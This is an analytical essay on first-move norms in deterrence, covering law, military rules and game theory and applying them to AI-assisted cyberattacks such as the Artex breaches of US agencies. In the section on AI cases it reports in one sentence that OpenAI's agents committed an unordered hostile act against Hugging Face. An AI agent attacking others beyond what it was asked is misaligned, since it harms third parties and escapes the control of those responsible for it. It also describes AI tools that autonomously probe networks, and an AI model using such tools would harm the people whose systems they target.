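# First-move norms in deterrence and AI-related conflict

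## What a rule of waiting for a hostile act requires

A first-move norm is a rule that forbids a party to use force until the other side has committed a visible hostile act. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force that has begun. Owning weapons or wanting to use them does not count. Strategists argued over such restraint through the Cold War, when each nuclear power had to consider whether it could risk letting the other shoot first. The argument has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), partly because AI systems can now carry out much of a cyberattack without a person guiding each step.

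Late in 2026 the United States faced a mild version of the choice governed by a rule of waiting for a hostile act. Hackers had broken into systems at several government agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, and US officials suspected that a group tied to China had done it with an AI-powered tool named Artex, according to Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Chinese Hackers Suspected of Breaches at CIA and FBI* explains that a hacker gives Artex a general task, and the tool then surveys the network, looks for weaknesses and tries one way in after another. It was unclear at first how serious the breaches were. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was an unclassified one for analysing public information, and that investigators had not established whether the intruders took anything especially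 sensitive. China denied involvement.

The use of Artex did not by itself identify the attacker. A Chinese engineer had released the tool that summer to help organisations defend themselves, and hackers then adapted it, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. Gulf News adds that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex consoles exposed on the internet. The FBI's public alert about the tool did not connect it to the agency breaches or blame China for them.

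*Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, a chapter from a National Academies study of US cyberattack policy, describes a far worse case. An attack on the American air traffic control system crashes a number of planes and kills several hundred people. Technical evidence does not establish who did it. Weeks later, uncertain evidence from human sources and intercepted signals suggests that a particular state could be responsible. In the first days of such a crisis, a government would be under heavy pressure to respond without knowing who was responsible. If the traces also led to an AI system, the government might not know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

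### The three demands of the norm

Under a rule of waiting for a hostile act, a government may use force only if a hostile act has occurred, the act is visible, and the government's intended target committed it.

In computer networks, it is often hard to tell whether a hostile act has occurred. The National Academies imagine the United States planting software in a military system of Zendia, an invented rival, and leaving it switched off. Zendia may well date the attack from the planting, and the United States from the moment it switches the software on. Spying adds to the difficulty, because the tools for stealing data can closely resemble the tools for doing damage. In another of the chapter's scenarios, Zendia copies unclassified files from US military networks and breaks nothing, but the American press reports 300 "cyberattacks" and public anger pushes the government toward an aggressive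 reply. A first-move norm would forbid a forcible reply in that case, since copying files is not a use of force on any ordinary reading. Most of what officials described in the Artex breaches also seems to fall short of a use of force, although the Agriculture Department did report disruption to its farm loan systems. President Trump treated the affair as routine espionage, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us."

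There is good reason to require that outsiders, and not only the victim, be able to see the hostile act. If a government could count an act that it alone had seen, nobody else could tell whether it had kept the rule or invented a pretext. But the victim of a cyberattack may be sure of what happened and still be unable to show it, since a crippled factory may look intact from the street. The National Academies point out that without pictures of the damage, outsiders must weigh one government's word against another's.

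Automated attacks may be easier to detect in one respect, since the tools behind them, according to Google, sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous forensic traces (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). But there are also more attacks, so a grave one could be missed among them. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, has responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI attack tools, and its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies they had affected (Greig 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

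The requirement that a response target the party responsible for the hostile act usually takes the longest to meet, because traces of an attack do not show who ordered it. Attribution is strategists' term for finding out who carried out an act and whether anyone ordered it. In times of tension, private "patriotic hackers" often attack the other side on their own initiative, and the National Academies expect the victim to blame the hackers' government. The victim would sometimes be right, since a government can direct such hackers, or merely tolerate them, while denying involvement. A third party can also attack one rival while posing as the other, hoping to start a war between them.

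### Deterrence, escalation and striking first

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening to punish it or to make it fail. US nuclear policy toward the Soviet Union was based on deterrence by punishment, with the threat that an attack would bring ruinous retaliation. Deterrence by denial relies on defences, such as protective suits that limit the effect of a chemical attack. A government can signal either by what it sends to a region. According to RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran*, the ability to reinforce quickly signals denial, while extra strike forces signal punishment.

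The difference matters for a rule of waiting because punishment, unlike denial, requires knowing who attacked. A well-defended network frustrates criminals, foreign spy services and runaway programs alike. However, the National Academies doubt that a whole society can harden its computers well enough to deter anyone, citing decades of disappointing experience.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows the economist Thomas Schelling in treating deterrence as a threat combined with an assurance. The adversary must believe that it will escape punishment if it complies. A first-move norm provides that assurance if the adversary believes in the norm. Without the assurance, the threat may fail to deter. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of pre-emptive and preventive attack for the US Air Force, warns that enemies who expect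 the United States to overthrow them whatever they do have little to lose, so threats of retaliation are unlikely to stop them from striking first.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a study that includes advice for the US Air Force, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Escalation can be deliberate, as when a state answers a cyberattack with a missile strike, or accidental, as when a pilot bombs the wrong target. It can also be inadvertent, when one side intends an act but doesn't consider it escalatory and the other side does, as Zendia might on finding the dormant software.

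Pre-emption and prevention are both ways of striking first, and people often confuse them. Pre-emption means attacking because an enemy attack seems imminent. Israel did this to Egypt in 1967, and RAND calls the resulting Six-Day War arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war of the previous century. Prevention means attacking when no enemy attack is imminent, because a rival is expected to become more dangerous later. Israel did this when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for both, which blurred a distinction that lawyers and historians had long kept.

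A first-move norm rules out both, so it is stricter than much legal opinion, which accepts some pre-emption under tests such as the nineteenth-century *Caroline* formula. Evidence of an imminent attack, which military rules describe as hostile intent, does not satisfy the norm, however strong it is.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, did much to strengthen the idea by showing that the number of weapons a country has is a poor guide to whether it has this ability. The journalist Richard Rovere had supposed that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even in hardened shelters at ten separate sites, each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack. Missile submarines became the standard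 example of a force that would survive, because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a first strike.

### What the norm leaves open

The norm permits force once the other side has acted, so it differs from pacifism, which rejects force altogether. Before that point it restricts only force, and a government can still disconnect machines, expel diplomats, gather evidence and negotiate. After the Artex attacks, CISA urged agencies to expose fewer systems to the internet and to store their logs where an intruder cannot alter them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Both measures are compatible with waiting, and the protected logs make waiting more useful.

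Proportionality is a separate rule that limits how large a response may be, while the first-move norm concerns whether a state may use force yet. A state could wait for a hostile act and then respond with wildly excessive force, or it could strike first with a very small attack. In practice, the two rules share a difficulty. The National Academies note that a commensurate response requires knowledge of the damage, which may stay uncertain for a considerable time after a cyberattack.

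A state that adopts the norm can still escalate after it has been attacked. It can respond with a different kind of weapon from the one the attacker used, and the National Academies see no reason in principle why a government could not answer a cyberattack with physical force. The norm also does not cover seizing the initiative in a war that has already begun. RAND uses a separate term, "operational preemption", for such moves, which include hitting enemy forces before they disperse.

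### The two errors

A government that must decide under uncertainty might retaliate against a state that did not attack it, because it believed a false alarm, mistook espionage for an attack or blamed the wrong state. It might also wait until it can no longer retaliate, either because its bombers have been destroyed on their runways or because it has survived but can no longer reach its forces. Wohlstetter lists making and communicating the decision to retaliate among the hurdles that a second-strike force must clear, and an attack on communications could prevent retaliation even if every weapon survived.

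RAND reduces the choice to two quantities, the certainty of the threat and the first-strike advantage, which is how much better a party fares by striking first than by being struck first. A little algebra shows how they interact. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to attack, *D* the extra loss from waiting if it is, and *F* the loss from striking if it is not. Striking has the lower expected cost when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

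*p* > *F* / (*D* + *F*).

If a mistaken strike would do four times as much harm as a mistaken delay, the government should be more than 80 per cent sure before it acts, but if the delay would do four times as much harm, it need only be more than 20 per cent sure. The same calculation applies after an attack of unknown origin, with *p* as the probability that the suspect did it.

A first-move norm replaces the calculation with a fixed line: no value of *p* justifies striking before a visible hostile act. This discards information, which is wasteful in some cases. RAND thinks striking first was a relatively easy choice for Israel in 1967, when the threat seemed nearly certain and the advantage large, though it also calls such situations extremely rare. The main argument for a fixed line is that governments estimate *p* badly in a crisis. The National Academies expect leaders who lack information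 to assume the worst, and expect rivals in a tense period to take less care over attribution. Both habits raise the estimate of *p* when it matters most. An adversary can also know a fixed line in advance, unlike a private calculation.

After an attack, a government still has to decide how sure it must be about who was responsible, and the norm does not specify a level of certainty.

For the Artex breaches, waiting seems to do little harm. The National Academies see no conceivable way for one state to eliminate another's ability to launch cyberattacks, so the United States could probably respond about as well in a month as on the first day. It might even respond better later, because an attacker knows when it will strike and can tighten its own defences just beforehand, so an immediate counterattack would meet them at their strongest. Speed matters a great deal for defence, since in some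 cases Artex users gained privileged access to a network in under three hours, but a defender can respond by closing the network without knowing who the intruder is. The air traffic case is harder because, if another wave of crashes might follow, *D* is large and defence may not be able to reduce it in time.

### The AI cases

An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out the steps toward a given goal by itself, often by operating other software. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Somebody else may turn a developer's model into an agent, so the developer may not be the one who sets the agent's goal.

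These definitions matter for three situations in which the norm may not be a usable guide. In one, a state fears that advanced AI will give a rival a decisive advantage. Training a model is not an attack, so the rival may not have committed a hostile act. Some strategists would still have states threaten sabotage to stop the training, as in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Lonergan doubts that such threats can work well against AI development, since the threatening state may have no reliable sign that its rival is nearing the crucial point. She thinks deterring particular uses of AI is more feasible.

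AI systems can also commit hostile acts that no one ordered, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even when such an act is easy to see, it may be unclear who is responsible. Those responsible could include the agent, the developer, the user who started the agent and the state where the developer is based. Private firms lead AI development, and Lonergan points out that their interests may differ from those of governments trying to practise deterrence.

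AI advisers help a government judge whether an attack has happened, who is behind it and what to do next. Better analysis could reduce both errors. Lonergan says this benefit depends on reliable algorithms and data with little bias, and she warns that even the engineers who build these models struggle to trace how one reached a given conclusion. A leader with minutes to decide would have to trust the estimate of *p* without a way to check it.

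## Where a hostile act begins in law and military rules

Lawyers, governments and armed forces already have rules about when force may start, but these rules set the threshold at different points between owning a weapon and completing an attack. Four cases help compare them. A rival's fleet is sailing toward the defender's coast but has not fired. A rival has called up its reserves and massed an army at the border. Engineers discover that a power grid's controls contain dormant code that an intruder abroad could activate at any time. Military network staff catch an AI agent probing the network for weaknesses before the agent has done any damage. A first-move norm forbids force in all four cases because no attack has begun.

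### The Caroline formula

Legal discussions usually start with the burning of the *Caroline*, a small American steamer. Late in 1837, rebels against the British colonial government in Canada were camped on an island in the Niagara River, and American sympathisers used the ship to carry them supplies and arms. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and let it drift over Niagara Falls. One American probably died, according to Waxman's *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (2018), a review of a history by the law professor Craig Forcese.

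In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, told the British that they had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In a less famous part of the letter, excerpted in *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), he required Britain to show that warning the people on the ship would have been useless, that the militia could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing it would not have been enough. Even a real necessity would justify only the force it required. Lord Ashburton, a later British envoy, accepted the legal test but continued to dispute the facts.

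Lawyers now cite the formula as authority for striking first at an imminent threat, but the raid itself is a poor example of a first strike. The rebels had occupied Canadian territory weeks earlier, and had shelled the mainland and ships on the river. Forcese therefore regards the raid as an effort to weaken an attack already under way. Waxman agrees, and admits that he got this wrong in earlier accounts. On those facts, even a first-move norm would have allowed force against the rebels. The remaining dispute was over whether the militia could use force in a neutral country. The colonial side argued that the American authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to stop the rebels, and governments still use almost the same words about armed groups abroad.

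Webster's formula would permit an attack on the fleet only when its aircraft or missiles were about to launch and no warning could turn it back. It would rarely permit an attack on the army, since a government can mobilise in order to bargain and may send the troops home again. In the two cyber cases, the formula rules out force however close an attack is, because the defenders can remove the code or block the agent and so still have a "choice of means".

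### What Article 51 allows

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 protects an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have argued over those two phrases ever since. Some hold that an attack must actually occur first, a restrictive reading that comes very close to a first-move norm. Others stress the word "inherent" and argue that the Charter preserved an existing customary right to meet imminent attacks.

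The United Nations report *A more secure world* (2004), by a panel the secretary-general appointed, said that a threatened state may use force if an attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it and the action is proportionate. The panel admitted that the language of Article 51 of the UN Charter is restrictive, but it opposed rewriting or reinterpreting the article. These positions are consistent only if the permission comes from customary law rather than the Charter's text, and those who read the article restrictively deny that it does. The International Court of Justice could settle the question but, according to the Law Gazette, has never formally ruled on it.

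Even a literal reading of "occurs" leaves open when an attack starts. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued that it starts once the attacker has committed itself in an apparently irrevocable way. On his view, if the United States had found the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, it could have attacked them before any bombs fell. But it would have needed to know the fleet's orders. Outsiders would have seen only ships at sea, which might have been exercising or bluffing, and the United States might not have been able to publish the intelligence that showed otherwise.

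Under either reading, self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and the necessity can lapse. *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* extracts two judgments of the International Court of Justice on this point. In 1986 the United States claimed that its measures against Nicaragua protected El Salvador from rebels whom Nicaragua was helping. The court found no necessity for the measures because they began several months after the Salvadoran government had completely repulsed the rebels' main offensive. In 2003 the court was not satisfied that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, which followed a missile strike on one ship and the mining of another, were necessary. US forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", and there was no evidence that the United States had ever complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms.

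These rulings create a difficulty for a government that waits for a hostile act and then waits again to learn who committed it. By the time it is sure, the danger may have passed, and with it the legal right to use force. The Nicaragua ruling depended more on the danger having ended than on the number of months, so a victim that could show further attacks were likely would have a better case. But a victim that took six months to identify who was behind a single crippling cyberattack might have no lawful way to respond with force.

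### Beyond imminence

The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, thinks Webster's test is too narrow. He would allow a first strike at the point of "sufficient threat", when the enemy has shown a manifest intent to injure, its active preparations make that intent a real danger, and waiting would greatly magnify the risk. The signs must be current and particular, so a rival's bad record is not enough. Boasts, insults and the ordinary build-up of an arms race do not count either, unless the build-up breaks an agreed limit. The point about arms races matters for the later question of whether training a powerful AI model could count.

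Walzer thinks mobilisations, troop movements and naval blockades can justify a first strike in some contexts but not in others. The massed army could therefore meet his standard before it was about to attack. Suppose its government has said it intends to destroy the defender, and the defender relies on reservists it cannot keep in uniform for long. Each week of waiting then weakens the defender, and Walzer would probably let it strike first. He defended Israel's first strike in 1967 on similar grounds, although he thought Egypt probably did not intend to start the war.

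Walzer concedes that his phrase is "necessarily vague" and that such a rule leaves much to human judgement. He argues in its defence that leaders do make these judgements and that the rest of us do not condemn all of them. This is a good reason to think a strict rule would sometimes condemn a justified attack. It is a weaker reason to give leaders the looser rule in advance, because people looking back on a crisis know much more about the enemy than the leaders did.

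The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went further. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, noted that jurists had usually looked for "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces preparing to attack". The Bush administration argued that terrorists and hostile states could now hide their weapons and use them without warning, so it proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It would act even if the time and place of the enemy's attack remained uncertain, and it held that the case for acting grew with the size of the threat. In the earlier formula, a larger *D* lowers the probability that a government needs before it strikes.

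O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, objected to this blurring of pre-emption with prevention. The administration had a point about concealment, which applies to dormant code as well as to hidden chemical weapons. But a visible mobilisation gave other governments evidence they could check, and the strategy offered no substitute. It warned states not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression but did not explain how to recognise such a pretext.

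*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, describes a category of self-defence between imminence and prevention. It reserves the term "anticipatory" self-defence for responses to an attack that is about to happen, such as a missile launch. "Pre-emptive" self-defence halts a tangible course of action that the victim has good reason to think will soon become an attack. The massed army could fall into this middle category, but a rival that is merely growing stronger could not.

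The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what can happen when imminence is not tied to a particular attack. The US ambassador set out the legal case in the United Nations document *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He argued that any judgement of imminence had to account for Iran's "decades of consistently malign foreign and domestic conduct", beginning with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979. Walzer excludes this kind of argument because he requires current and particular signs.

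Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), whose author has helped draft such letters, found no evidence of an imminent threat in the ambassador's account. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran had posed no imminent threat. Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the week after the attack, which casts doubt on the claim that Washington had exhausted peaceful means. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the US position in 1981, when Washington joined the Security Council in condemning Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor and held that a state's military capacity to injure another could not by itself justify force.

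The ambassador also argued that the war was only the latest stage of an armed conflict already under way in June 2025, which would mean there was no first move to justify. Just Security replies that a ceasefire had ended that fighting, and that the laws governing conduct within a war do not permit a state to start a new one. Egypt made a similar claim in 1967, and Walzer pointed out that a continuing state of war would entitle either side to strike first. A government that is free to choose when a conflict began can nearly always find an earlier hostile act by the other side.

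Iran also invoked Article 51. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) observes that at the outset only one of the two claims could be right, because there is no right of self-defence against self-defence. Under Article 51, the Security Council is meant to take over from the defending state, but it did not resolve the original claims. On 11 March it voted thirteen to none, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking Bahrain.

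*If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a law review commentary, argues that this sort of practice gradually changes the law, and that self-defence has grown more permissive to suit the strongest states. The reaction to the Iran war is some evidence against this. Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. But that did not stop the war, and a government planning its defence has to expect that a powerful rival may define imminence loosely.

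### Hostile intent in rules of engagement

A warship's commander cannot consult the Security Council before responding to an approaching aircraft, so armed forces issue rules of engagement, which are standing orders about when their members may use force. The 2005 US standing rules allow self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Hostile acts include force that directly impedes the mission of US forces, and hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of force.

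Under the rules, "imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and commanders at any level may judge imminence from the facts they have. A commander might infer intent from a radar that is guiding a weapon onto the ship, or from an aircraft that keeps approaching after repeated warnings. No single sign is conclusive. A civilian pilot may not hear a warning, and a hostile pilot may give no sign of intent before firing. American crews made both errors in the Persian Gulf, when the crew of USS *Stark* failed to defend their ship in 1987 and the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988.

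Rules that let a commander act on hostile intent depart from the first-move norm, but only in a narrow set of cases. They are usually meant to protect one unit from one attacker, when the threat will soon either become an attack or end. If one vessel in an approaching fleet was about to shoot at a ship, the ship could fire on that vessel, but the rules would not by themselves authorise an attack on the whole fleet. Troops at a border could not open fire on an army merely because it had assembled.

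Intent is much harder to judge in a network, where scanning for weaknesses can be followed by an attack, a theft of documents or nothing. Dormant code shows what its owner could do, but a commander would need other evidence to conclude that the owner was about to do it.

### No-first-use pledges

A no-first-use pledge is a promise not to use nuclear weapons unless another state uses them first. China made one on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and promised to keep it at all times and under all circumstances. The pledge is stricter than a first-move norm in that it forbids nuclear retaliation even after a devastating conventional invasion. But it is much looser in that it allows China to start a conventional war, for example by sinking an approaching fleet with ordinary missiles.

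Critics doubt no-first-use promises because they are easy to make and hard to verify, since a missile kept for retaliation can also be used first. The Soviet Union made such a promise in 1982, but after the Cold War, Warsaw Pact plans for early nuclear use were found in East German archives. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. China's threshold is also uncertain. Some Chinese strategists have suggested that Beijing might treat the destruction of its nuclear missiles by conventional bombs as a nuclear attack. A country that launches on warning, before any enemy warhead has landed, relies on its sensors to detect that the other side has moved. The Pentagon believes that China is developing the ability to do this.

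Defenders of China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first cite its nuclear forces as evidence. For decades China had a small arsenal and stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which would have made a first strike both difficult and foolish. This was better evidence than the pledge alone, but it has weakened as China has expanded its arsenal and built hundreds of new silos, although a larger force can also help ensure that some weapons survive a first strike. The United States has declined to make the same pledge, partly because its allies rely on the possibility of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack.

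### When a cyber operation becomes an armed attack

The *Tallinn Manual* is the best-known attempt to apply these rules to cyber operations. A group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. It is not a treaty and binds nobody. Under its second edition, from 2017, whether a cyber operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", a phrase from the 1986 Nicaragua judgment. An operation that kills people or causes serious physical destruction can be an armed attack. Espionage and brief interruptions of inessential services are not. The experts disagreed about operations that cause enormous harm without physical damage, such as one that crashes a major stock exchange.

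States also disagree about which uses of force give rise to a right of self-defence. The United States holds that any unlawful use can, while many other governments follow the International Court of Justice in reserving that right for the gravest uses. France declared in 2019 that a cyberattack might qualify as an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage or paralysed large parts of the country's activity. France might therefore treat a long blackout with no deaths as an armed attack while other states did not, so an attacker trying to stay below the threshold would have trouble knowing where it lies.

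The manual distinguishes between two kinds of dormant code. Code that will activate by itself under conditions that are likely to arise resembles naval mines laid in a shipping lane, and the experts would treat an attack as imminent. Code that waits for a remote command only gives its owner the capability to attack. It becomes an imminent attack once the owner has decided to use it and the victim must act or lose the chance to defend itself. The distinction is sensible, but the victim can examine only the code, not whether a foreign official has decided to use it.

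The power-grid case is close to what American agencies described in February 2024. They warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport operators so that they could disrupt these services in a crisis. The hackers mostly used legitimate tools and stolen passwords instead of planting special code, which made them harder to find. The FBI had already used a court order to remove malware from hundreds of hijacked American routers that the group was using. This weakened the group's position without any use of force against China.

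The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy adopted a more active alternative, "defend forward," which means disrupting hostile activity at its source, including activity well short of armed conflict. Supporters argue that rivals in cyberspace are in constant contact, so a defender that waits for a grave attack will lose a great deal through small intrusions. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, according to press reports, US Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign.

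This departs from waiting, but it does not necessarily break a first-move norm, which restricts only force. Disconnecting a propaganda office for a day injures nobody and destroys nothing. Wrecking the office's equipment would be harder to defend. The policy also puts American operators inside foreign networks before any attack, so the United States could be the intruder in the power-grid case as well as the engineers. The other side may mistake the operators' access for preparation to do damage.

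### The four cases compared

The table applies the main standards to the bare facts of each case. China's pledge has no row because it would bar nuclear weapons in all four cases and doesn't cover other kinds of force.

| Standard | Fleet under way | Mobilised army | Dormant code in a grid | AI agent probing a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-move norm | No | No | No | No |
| Article 51, restrictive reading | No, unless the attack has irrevocably started | No | No | No |
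| Imminent threat (Caroline; *Tallinn Manual* for cyber) | If about to attack and nothing else would stop it | Rarely | Only if use is imminent and removal would fail | No |
| Walzer's sufficient threat | If intent is manifest and waiting greatly raises the risk | On the same conditions | Rarely, if removal is possible | No |
| US strategy of 2002 | Probably | Probably | Arguably, if the damage could be vast | Unlikely |
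| US rules of engagement | Against a ship about to fire | Against a unit about to fire | Not on the code alone | Not on the probing alone |

The standards differ most over the army, because a mobilisation is visible and dangerous but still reversible, and hardly at all over the AI agent. The agent's speed may force defenders to block it within minutes, but none of these rules treats the need for a fast defence as permission to attack the state the agent seems to come from.

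The answer for dormant code depends on whether the defenders can remove it, which is an engineering question that lawyers cannot settle. If they can, force is unnecessary under nearly every standard. If they cannot find every copy, or if removing one might set off the rest, the case becomes much more like that of the fleet. The defenders would still need evidence that the intruder was about to use the code, and striking the intruder might not disable the code.

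## When waiting is safer than striking first

Two governments that both prefer peace may still attack each other if each fears that the other is about to strike. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A first-move norm requires a government to wait despite this fear. Whether waiting is wise depends on how much damage a surprise attack would do and on what the other side expects the government to do.

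Schelling's example was a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar in the house at night. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the homeowner thinks the burglar may shoot out of fright, and so is tempted to shoot first. The burglar can guess this, which gives him more reason to shoot, and the homeowner can guess that too. Schelling called this mutual growth of fear a "multiplier" effect. He wanted to know whether two rational people who understood their predicament could fall victim to it, or whether someone had to panic.

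The earlier formula for deciding whether to strike treated *p*, the probability that the enemy is about to attack, as a fact to estimate, like the chance of rain. In Schelling's problem, *p* depends partly on the enemy's estimate of whether it is about to be attacked.

### A worked example

Suppose two rivals have nuclear forces that a surprise attack could largely destroy. If both wait, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, the victim loses 100 and the attacker loses 20, because the victim retaliates with its few surviving weapons. If both strike, each loses 60. The right-hand column of the table shows how these losses change if both sides have a second-strike capability.

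| | Vulnerable forces | Secure forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| Strike while the other waits | −20 | −55 |
| Wait while the other strikes | −100 | −65 |
| Both strike | −60 | −60 |
| Striking is better if *p* exceeds | 1/3 | 11/12 |

With vulnerable forces, a side that waits can expect to lose 100*p*. A side that strikes loses 60 with probability *p* and 20 otherwise, for an expected loss of 20 + 40*p*. Striking is therefore better when 100*p* > 20 + 40*p*, or *p* > 1/3. The earlier formula, *F* / (*D* + *F*), gives the same threshold, with *F* = 20 for the loss from a needless strike and *D* = 40 for the extra loss from waiting when an attack is coming. A government that put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent would do better to strike, even though it thought its rival would probably wait.

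Mutual waiting is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. A side that struck a waiting rival would lose 20 instead of nothing. But mutual striking is also an equilibrium, since a side that waited while its rival struck would lose 100 instead of 60. Rational sides could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria. In a symmetrical game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the one a side would make if it thought the other equally likely to wait or to strike. A 1/2 chance that the other side strikes is well above the 1/3 at which striking becomes the better choice, so mutual striking is risk-dominant, although each side would be 60 better off if both waited.

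If both sides move their missiles to submarines, retaliation raises the first striker's loss to 55, and the victim, which keeps much of its force, loses 65. A government that puts the probability of an attack at *p* has an expected loss of 55 + 5*p* if it strikes and 65*p* if it waits, so striking makes sense only if *p* is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The first-strike advantage has fallen from 80 to 10. Mutual striking is still an equilibrium, but barely, because a side that expects an attack reduces its loss by only 5 if it also strikes. Mutual waiting is now the risk-dominant equilibrium.

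On these numbers, both sides' thresholds rise even if only one side has submarines. That side's threshold rises from 1/3 to 4/5, because it loses less by waiting. The vulnerable side's rises to about 58 per cent, because it would suffer retaliation if it struck. Both thresholds are above one half, so mutual waiting is again risk-dominant. A government can therefore have good reason to want its rival's missiles to be hard to destroy, since a rival with secure missiles loses less by waiting.

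A first-move norm can do the most good when forces are vulnerable. If each side is fairly confident that the other will keep the norm, *p* stays below 1/3 and waiting is the better choice. But a side that keeps the norm when its rival does not will lose 100 instead of 60. The norm is much easier to keep when forces are secure, because it rules out only strikes that a government would want to make when more than 92 per cent sure of an attack. It is still useful in that case if governments in a crisis tend to be surer of an attack than they should be.

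This assumes that neither side wants to attack a rival that is waiting. If a surprise attack left the attacker 10 better off, striking would be the better choice for any value of *p*, and mutual waiting would no longer be an equilibrium in a single encounter. Only the prospect of later punishment could then deter the attacker.

### How small doubts spread

The worked example does not by itself produce Schelling's multiplier. Suppose each government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other has a reckless leader who will attack regardless. That is below the threshold, so a sensible government can wait and can expect a sensible rival to do the same. The estimated chance of attack therefore stays at 5 per cent. It can grow only if governments differ in how much danger they will tolerate before they act and cannot see each other's limits.

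Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two governments that decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. A government that stays unarmed while its rival arms suffers a loss, *d*, and one that arms alone makes a small gain, *μ*. Each government has its own cost of arming, *c*, which only it knows. Most would prefer that nobody arm. A few have costs below *μ*, so they arm whatever they expect the rival to do.

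For example, suppose *d* is 100, *μ* is 2, and costs vary evenly between 0 and 80. Only one government in forty has a cost below 2. But a government with a cost of 4 will also arm, because a 2.5 per cent risk of losing 100, together with the small gain from arming alone, outweighs its cost. Once each side takes such governments into account, the chance of facing an armed rival is 5.6 per cent, so governments with slightly higher costs arm too. The chance rises to 9.3 per cent, then to 13.9 per cent, and after eleven rounds every government arms. These rounds are steps in each government's reasoning, so no time has to pass between them.

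Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this result the multiplier condition. Let *F*(*c*) be the share of governments whose cost is *c* or less. The condition is that

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*

for every possible cost. In words, if all governments with lower costs than yours are going to arm, your expected loss from staying unarmed is at least as great as the cost of arming. When the condition holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the truly aggressive governments are.

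The condition fails if there are too few governments in the middle. Suppose one government in forty had a cost below 2 and all the rest had costs above 40. A 2.5 per cent risk would not persuade any of the rest to arm, so arming would spread no further. Mutual arming would still be an equilibrium, but restraint would also be possible. So the number of fanatics matters less than the number of nervous governments that a small risk would push into arming.

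Risk dominance is a poor guide here. Mutual restraint would be risk-dominant for two governments that each had a cost of 60 and knew this about each other. But both arm if those same costs are hidden and the multiplier condition is met.

Baliga and Sjöström show that a contagion of fear cannot take hold if both sides know one player's preferences. A government known to be reluctant to arm gives its rival little to fear, and it can count on the rival seeing this. By the same reasoning, a first-move norm might prevent a panic even if only one side had clearly adopted it, as long as the other side had no wish to exploit its patience. But it is difficult to make the commitment known, since a government planning an attack would also claim to be patient.

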